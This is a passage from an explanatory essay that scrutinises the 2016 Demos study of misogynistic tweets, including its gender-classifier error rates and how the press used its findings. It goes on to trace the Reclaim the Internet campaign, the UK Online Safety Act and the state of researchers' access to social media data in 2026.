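| Share from women | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 42% | All aggressive tweets, including those from institutions |
| 47% | Aggressive tweets from accounts classed as male or female |
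| 50% | The rounded figure in most press reports |
| 52% | Echidne's own figure after leaving out institutions |
| 55% | The World Economic Forum's figure for "propagators" |

The 47% is the most useful of these figures and comes from dividing 42 by 90. Echidne made the same calculation but wrote that 52% were female and 47% male, apparently swapping the two. The 50% is a fair rounding for tweets, but Chan (2016), in *Twitter Users Call Women These Two Terms 10,000 Times a Day*, applied it to the offenders. The share of tweets equals the share of people only if men and women send the same number each.

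The World Economic Forum didn't explain its 55%. It may be a share of accounts, which could differ from the share of tweets if abusive men tweeted more often than abusive women. Or it may come from a manual check in which a Demos analyst found fewer men than the program had.

Echidne also noticed that the "institution" category seemed to include people whose gender the program couldn't determine. Women sent 42% of the aggressive tweets if all of these people were men, and 52% if all of them were women. That range alone covers most of the difference between the published numbers.

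### How far the gender figure could be wrong

Demos put the gender classifier's accuracy at about 85%, based on a 2015 comparison with survey answers. That is ordinary for programs of this kind, some of which exceed 90%. Echidne objected that Demos gave no reference for the comparison, so readers couldn't check the figure. The figure may have come from a project in which CASM and the polling company Ipsos MORI compared Twitter with face-to-face surveys. Demos described that project in *The Representivity Puzzle* (2015), but the announcement contains nothing about the accuracy of gender classification.

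An error rate of 15% sounds large enough to ruin the finding. If the program was equally likely to misjudge men and women, though, most of the mistakes cancel out. The correction formula for abusive tweets works here too, with 85% as the chance of identifying a woman correctly and 15% as the chance of mistaking a man for a woman:

true female share = (0.467 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = about 45%

A program can misidentify the gender of many individual senders and still give a good estimate for the whole group, as long as its errors are balanced. Splinter therefore went too far when it argued that the finding was worthless because there was "no way to determine the gender" of the senders.

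Unbalanced errors distort the estimate much more. If the program identified 95% of women correctly but only 75% of men, it would still average 85% on a test with equal numbers of each, but the true female share would be about 31%. With the two rates reversed, the share would be about 60%. Such errors are often unbalanced. In a small survey of Twitter users, Twitter's system had assigned the wrong gender to 16% of straight women and 8% of straight men.

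The evidence is mixed on whether CASM's program overcounted men or women. After one of its analysts checked 250 of the aggressive tweets by hand, Demos concluded that the program had "slightly over-estimated" the male share, which would put the female share above 47%. But a sample of 250 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 47% from 50%. *Who Tweets in the United Kingdom?* (Sloan, 2017) used the British Social Attitudes Survey, which asks people directly, and found more men among British Twitter users than other programs had estimated from profiles. If CASM's program also undercounted men, the female share would be below 47%.

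Echidne's best point was that Demos didn't say how the analyst doing the hand check decided whether a sender was male or female. If the analyst relied on the same names and descriptions as the program, the check could show where the program had misread a profile, but not where the profile itself was misleading.

ITPro warned that the figures made no allowance for fake female accounts. A man who harasses women from an account called "Sophie" would probably be counted as a woman by both the program and the analyst. The 2015 survey comparison wouldn't settle the matter, because people who give their Twitter names to a polling company are unlikely to be using fake ones. Krasodomski-Jones defended the finding by pointing to the accounts that the senders followed. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on a sender's name, and someone who sets up a fake account to send abuse may not bother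 to follow convincing accounts, but it shows a person's interests more directly than their sex.

Deception about gender would have to be common to overturn the result. For women's true share to be 30%, men would have to send about a quarter of their aggressive tweets from accounts that looked female. That seems high for a collection of 450,000 accounts, most of which probably belonged to ordinary users, though nobody measured how often men did this.

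Automated accounts are a less obvious risk. CASM removed about 810,000 advertisements for pornography from the 2016 collection before sorting the rest. If its filter missed even 5% of the advertisements, about 43,000 remained among the 650,000 tweets. Many accounts that post such advertisements use women's names and photographs, and a classifier that relies on neighbouring words could easily label their language aggressive. In a 2015 paper with Ipsos MORI, CASM had recommended separating tweets by bots from tweets by people, so it knew about this kind of problem.

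### Banter, insults and threats

Mistakes by the text classifier can also distort the gender figure, even if the gender classifier is perfect. In 2014 Demos found that women were directing "slut" and "whore" at each other "both casually and offensively". If women use the words in banter more often than men do, and the classifier flags some of that banter as aggression, women's share of the abuse will look too large.

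The effect could be large. In the earlier example, with 85% recall and a 15% false-positive rate, about a third of the flagged tweets were harmless. If women sent 60% of those harmless tweets, they sent only about 40% of the truly aggressive ones. To rule this out, Demos would have had to test the text classifier separately on men's and women's tweets.

The 47% figure, even if correct, combines mild and violent abuse. Echidne thought it quite possible that women tweet misogyny about as often as men, since both grow up in the same culture and learn the same insults, but she doubted that they send the same kinds. The hateful tweets she had seen women receive often described sexual acts, many of them violent, that the sender wanted to perform and would need a male body to do so. She also pointed to voicemails left for the chairwoman of Nevada's Democratic Party, in which men and women expressed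 hostility differently. The Twitter user who told Splinter about threats and exposed identities similarly said that men were almost always responsible for them. These are anecdotes, but the Demos figure doesn't contradict them. If men sent nearly all the threats and women sent slightly more than half of the much more common insults, women's share of the total could still be close to half.

A larger study from the same year has the same weakness. Rappler reported that in Brandwatch's collection, which covered Britain and the United States from August 2012 to July 2016, women accounted for 52% of the "pejorative" conversation, close to Demos's result, but also for 53% of the "constructive" conversation. Women's share of the insults may therefore mostly reflect who was taking part in these conversations. The report on the study also suggested that many writers, including women, no longer consciously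 thought of the terms as offensive. That could well be true when someone calls a friend a slut, but it is unlikely to be true when someone sends a stranger a rape threat.

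## How Reclaim the Internet used the research, and what followed

Yvette Cooper announced a drive against online misogyny in September 2015, several months before Demos collected the tweets for its second study. On 17 December, the day The Guardian published *Online sexism should not be tolerated, says Yvette Cooper* (2015), she urged women on BBC radio to "reclaim the internet". According to HuffPost UK's *Yvette Cooper Says It's Time For 'Silenced' Women To 'Reclaim The Internet'*, her main worry was that young women were censoring themselves to avoid "persistent, co-ordinated abuse", which she compared to stalking. Jess Phillips, another Labour MP, wrote the same day that women were going quiet because the hatred wore them out, even when they didn't believe the threats. Anna Soubry, a Conservative MP, objected that the media had ignored abuse of Tory women for years.

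The slogan came from the Reclaim the Night marches of the 1970s and 1980s. Women who had been told to stay at home after dark marched together instead, and demanded that the police and local councils make the streets safe. By this analogy, telling women to leave Twitter is the same bad advice. The analogy is weaker on who should act, because streets are public and Twitter was a private company that wrote its own rules. The campaign therefore needed to persuade companies as well as the police.

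In April 2016, just after The Guardian had examined the abuse in its own comment pages, Cooper called for police, prosecutors and other media companies to follow its lead (*Yvette Cooper calls for greater monitoring of online harassment*, The Guardian, 2016). She also wanted the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a sample of the public about crimes they have experienced, to cover online threats, harassment and stalking. That would have given an estimate of how many people were victims, whereas the campaign had only a count of tweets when it launched a month later.

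Maria Miller, the Conservative chair of the Commons women and equalities committee, called for a "wholesale review" of the law. She argued that police had to rely on a patchwork of offences, and that a specific law on revenge pornography, then a year old, had already encouraged many more victims to come forward. The writer Polly Vernon said the problem went beyond illegal acts. Many people had mocked her on Twitter over a book, mostly under their own names and without realising they were bullying her, and she had almost stopped using the site.

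### The launch

Cooper, Miller, Phillips and the former Liberal Democrat minister Jo Swinson launched Reclaim the Internet at the House of Commons on 26 May 2016. In *Reclaim the internet… from the censors*, a hostile column in the online magazine spiked, Whelan also named the Labour MP Stella Creasy, but only as a supporter. A speaker from Girlguiding recounted in HuffPost UK's *Reclaiming the Internet* how she had described the effect of abuse on young people.

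The founders opened an online public consultation. *Reclaim the Internet campaign to tackle 'colossal' scale of online misogyny* (Matharu, 2016) lists its subjects: the role of police and prosecutors when abuse becomes a crime, the responsibilities of platforms and publishers, what employers and other organisations should do, support for victims, and education. In *Time to reclaim the internet*, Cooper admitted that nobody had all the answers and asked for ideas on everything from policing to "the wittiest way to take on a troll".

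Facebook backed Reclaim the Internet and acknowledged that it did not always take down misogynistic comments, according to The Week's *Online abuse*. Twitter replied that its rules already banned "hateful conduct" and that it was working with civil society leaders and academics to understand the problem.

The launch's main statistic came from Demos, which had counted 10,000 aggressive tweets sent to 6,500 people in Britain in three weeks. The campaign's other statistics came from NASUWT, a teachers' union, and the Revenge Porn Helpline. Half of the 1,300 teachers NASUWT questioned said that people had targeted them on social media over their work, and the helpline had taken almost 4,000 calls in a year. Neither figure measured misogyny among the general public, so the campaign relied on the Demos count for its claim about the scale of misogyny.

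### Two stories from one study

Journalists emphasized different findings. The Independent's headline called the scale of misogyny "colossal", The Washington Post's *Every 10 Seconds, Someone On Twitter Calls A Woman A 'Slut'* (2016) converted the international total into a rate, and Chan reported that women received the insults "10,000 Times a Day". Others focused on who sent the tweets. Shah went furthest, in *Study on Twitter misogyny finds men and women equally responsible*, and Splinter's headline also attributed half the misogyny to women. The Week listed "Half of misogynistic tweets are from women" first among five things to learn from the study. PinkNews' *Yvette Cooper leads campaign to 'reclaim the internet' from sexist trolls* omitted the women's share.

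Reporters writing on launch day could not properly check either number because Demos had not yet published its written report. The Washington Post worked from a news release.

Opponents soon used the finding about women against the campaign. Whelan wrote that a large proportion of trolls were reportedly young women, and took this as evidence that women don't need protection from online speech. She may have had other research in mind, since Demos hadn't estimated anyone's age. A reader commenting on *How not to reclaim the internet* (Bernal, 2016) went further, writing that women were more likely than men to abuse people online and asking why the campaign mentioned misogyny but not misandry. Demos had found that women sent slightly less than half of the abuse, and it had searched only for insults usually aimed at women, so it couldn't compare misogyny with misandry. Receiving hundreds of abusive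 messages is also no less harmful to a woman when half of them come from other women.

A Washington Post reporter asked why Twitter still left victims to report abusive tweets themselves if Demos's software could automatically separate abuse from jokes. Twitter had been testing its own detection program since April 2015, but its automatic quality filter still wasn't available to everyone.

Bernal, a legal scholar who sympathised with the campaign, warned against relying on algorithms in this way. He quoted Claire Hardaker, a Lancaster University linguist who had published a detailed critique of the Demos study, on how programs inevitably misclassify sarcasm, in-jokes and mock rudeness. These mistakes do more harm when a program deletes tweets than when it counts them, because errors in a count can cancel out. With the illustrative 85% recall and 15% false-positive rate used earlier, deleting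 every tweet CASM's classifier flagged would have removed about 72,000 harmless ones.

### The free-speech objection

Whelan would have objected even to a program that made no mistakes. She argued that free speech must be absolute, because any exception requires somebody to decide whose speech to protect, which turns a right into a privilege. Cooper had asked the public what more police and prosecutors should do. Whelan thought Cooper was inviting the authorities to monitor and control what people say online while claiming to defend free expression. She also thought the campaign demeaned women, because it implied that they could not take part in public argument until someone had silenced loud, rude men. She wrote that women could ignore the insults or stay away from Twitter.

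The campaign answered that people can defend free speech and still ask for more responsibility, and that abuse also restricts speech by driving people out of debate. Its evidence that abuse has this effect was personal testimony, such as Phillips's account of women going quiet. The Demos study couldn't support the claim because it counted messages sent and had no information about people who had stopped writing.

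Ignoring abuse is reasonable advice for someone who gets the occasional insult, but Bernal pointed out that a person who gets a hundred abusive messages a minute would spend all her time blocking people. Whelan also wanted to abolish all hate-speech laws and controls on expression, which is hard to defend in the case of rape threats.

Her worry about who decides is more serious, and Bernal partly shared it. He wrote that each side in an online quarrel commonly believes the other is the abuser, so a quick way to block accused accounts would give abusers a new way to attack their victims. He also opposed any real-name requirement, because people hiding from stalkers or violent partners need pseudonyms. Threats were already illegal, so the argument was largely about speech that is cruel but lawful. The 2016 study grouped threats and insults in a single "aggressive" category, so neither side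 could use it to show how much lawful speech was at stake.

### The July conference

The campaign held a conference in London on 18 July 2016, a month after the murder of the Labour MP Jo Cox. John Nimmo, who had gone to prison in 2014 for messages to Criado-Perez, had just pleaded guilty over a message to another Labour MP, Luciana Berger. Berger had reported threats, including one that she would "get it like Jo Cox did".

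By then Cooper was making firmer demands. According to The Guardian's *Yvette Cooper urges Labour leadership to do more to tackle online abuse* (2016), she had sent Labour's general secretary a draft code of conduct that called for expelling members who abused people online, and she wanted other parties to set new standards too. She asked for more openness from social media companies and more training for police in investigating online crime. She said online abuse was increasing hate crime offline, and pointed to a fivefold rise in hate crime since the EU referendum. The rise is weak evidence for her claim, because the referendum could have increased both online abuse and hate crime.

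*This is why we need to Reclaim the Internet* (MumsnetGuestPosts, 2016) is an account of the day, evidently by Phillips. Social media companies spoke of their passion for cleaning up their sites, the police and the Crown Prosecution Service agreed that they had to do more, and there were promises of investment in safety tools. The post mentions no sums or deadlines.

The post opens with two messages that Phillips received in the five minutes before she began writing. One told her to jump off a roof, and the other said she was too unattractive for anyone to rape. The Demos search would have missed both messages and the antisemitic abuse of Berger that the post quotes.

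### From the campaign to the Home Affairs Committee

Gulf News' *Making internet be safe for women* described the conference as the campaign's culmination, and evidence of what the campaign did afterwards is patchy. In 2017 Cooper wrote to Twitter with Sam Smethers of the Fawcett Society, a women's rights charity. IBTimes UK's *Twitter 'giving a platform to hatred and extremism'* still called her the founder of Reclaim the Internet. In the letter, quoted in IT Pro's *Labour MP criticises Twitter for not removing abuse tweets*, they complained that Twitter should not need more than four days to deal with sexual images purporting to show rape, and that it acted faster when the complaint came from the media or a public figure. Twitter replied that it was taking action against ten times as many abusive accounts each day as a year before, which did not address the complaint about delays.

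The public-service union UNISON was still using the Demos figure in 2018, when it cited 10,000 tweets "sent from UK accounts" in a conference motion, although the number seems to cover tweets received in Britain. The motion also repeated Amnesty's uncorrected count of 25,000 abusive messages to women MPs. It isn't clear when Reclaim the Internet ended, or whether anyone formally closed it.

Cooper continued the work as chair of the Home Affairs Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Home Office. The official record of the committee's *Hate crime* (2017) dates the start of its hate crime inquiry to 29 June 2016, before Cooper became chair. The published report gives the committee's reasons for the inquiry: Jo Cox's murder, attacks on ethnic minorities and foreigners after the referendum, and questions arising from its existing inquiry into antisemitism. The committee heard evidence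 on several subjects, including misogyny.

The one documented link to the Twitter research is the transcript of the Home Affairs Committee's *Hate Crime and its Violent Consequences* (2016), which lists Carl Miller, CASM's research director, as a witness on 15 November 2016, with Cooper in the chair. His appearance alone doesn't establish that he changed anyone's mind.

In March 2017 the committee questioned executives from Google, Facebook and Twitter for three hours. In response, spiked's *Yvette Cooper* (2017) called Cooper "the witchfinder-general of the web". On 1 May the committee concluded that the companies were "shamefully far" from tackling illegal and dangerous content, according to Wilkins's *Parliamentary Home Affairs Committee report on abuse, hate, and extremism online* (2017). It recommended that the government consult on stronger laws and a system of fines. In a statement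 reproduced by WiredGov, the committee warned against letting harassment drown out some voices, much as Cooper had in her article for the campaign. Her argument evidently carried over into the statement, though the Demos figures may not have.

### The law since 2023

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover. The committee had asked for fines in 2017, but that doesn't show that its request led to them, and it is even weaker evidence that the campaign or Demos did.

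Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act* that the act requires services to protect everyone from illegal content and under-18s from harmful content as well. The duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025, and the whole act should be in operation by mid-2027. Calling an adult a slut on social media is often neither illegal nor a danger to children, so much of what Demos counted probably falls outside these duties. Critics of the act disagree much as people did in 2016. Some see it as a threat to free expression, and others want it to be stronger.

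On 25 November 2025, Ofcom (2025) published separate guidance on the safety of women and girls, with nine areas for companies to improve. Ofcom's *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025) names misogynistic abuse, stalking, intimate image abuse and pile-ons, the kind of mass attack that Vernon had described nine years earlier. SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* (2025) notes that the guidance is voluntary and has no statutory force, but the domestic abuse charity Refuge explains that Ofcom expects companies to take some of the steps to meet their duties under the act. The other steps are good practice, which companies can choose not to follow. Ofcom has said it will report on how individual companies respond.

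The government followed with a strategy on violence against women and girls in December 2025, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) records. Forty-seven signatories, including Demos, later called the government's approach "fragmented and slow" and said Ofcom's enforcement was not urgent enough (PoliticsHome, *Dozens Of Organisations Urge Burnham To Strengthen Online Safety Laws*, 2026). In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

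### Repeating the study on X

Twitter shared its data generously in 2016, but in 2023 the company, now X, withdrew the free research API that academics' programs used to request tweets. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes this as part of a wider retreat from data sharing, in which Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

A team with enough money might still buy the tweets, if X's terms allowed it. A random sample of 10,000 relevant tweets would be enough to estimate the aggressive share to within about one percentage point, not counting the classifier's errors. But the team would have to rely on X to draw the sample randomly and to disclose the total number of relevant tweets.

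Boutopoulou was the lead author of a report by the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, an independent group that spent a year working on access to social media data in Britain. According to Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, the report concluded that researchers still face significant barriers and proposed three routes to better access.

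Web scraping, in which a program copies publicly visible pages, would come closest to repeating the 2016 study. Researchers already do it, but its legal position is uncertain, so the taskforce wants clearer guidance soon and statutory protection later. A scraper also collects only what the site displays, so its sample could be skewed in ways that are hard to detect.

The second route is data donation, in which people give researchers their own data from a platform. This would work better than a keyword search for studying what individual women receive, but women who volunteer may have had worse experiences than most.

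The taskforce's largest proposal is an independent body, set up by law, that would accredit researchers and give them secure access to data that platforms hold privately. European Union law already lets approved researchers request such data from the largest platforms. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created powers to set up a framework for online safety research, but the proposed body still needs funding, rules and a technical design. In July the 47 signatories accused the government of having "kicked into the long grass" any regulations on researchers' access.

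Ofcom has stronger powers. In February 2026 it ordered Meta, TikTok and X to disclose how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content. X called the order the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and put the cost at millions of pounds. The High Court rejected the companies' challenge on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The ruling concerns Ofcom's access to data and doesn't give independent researchers access.
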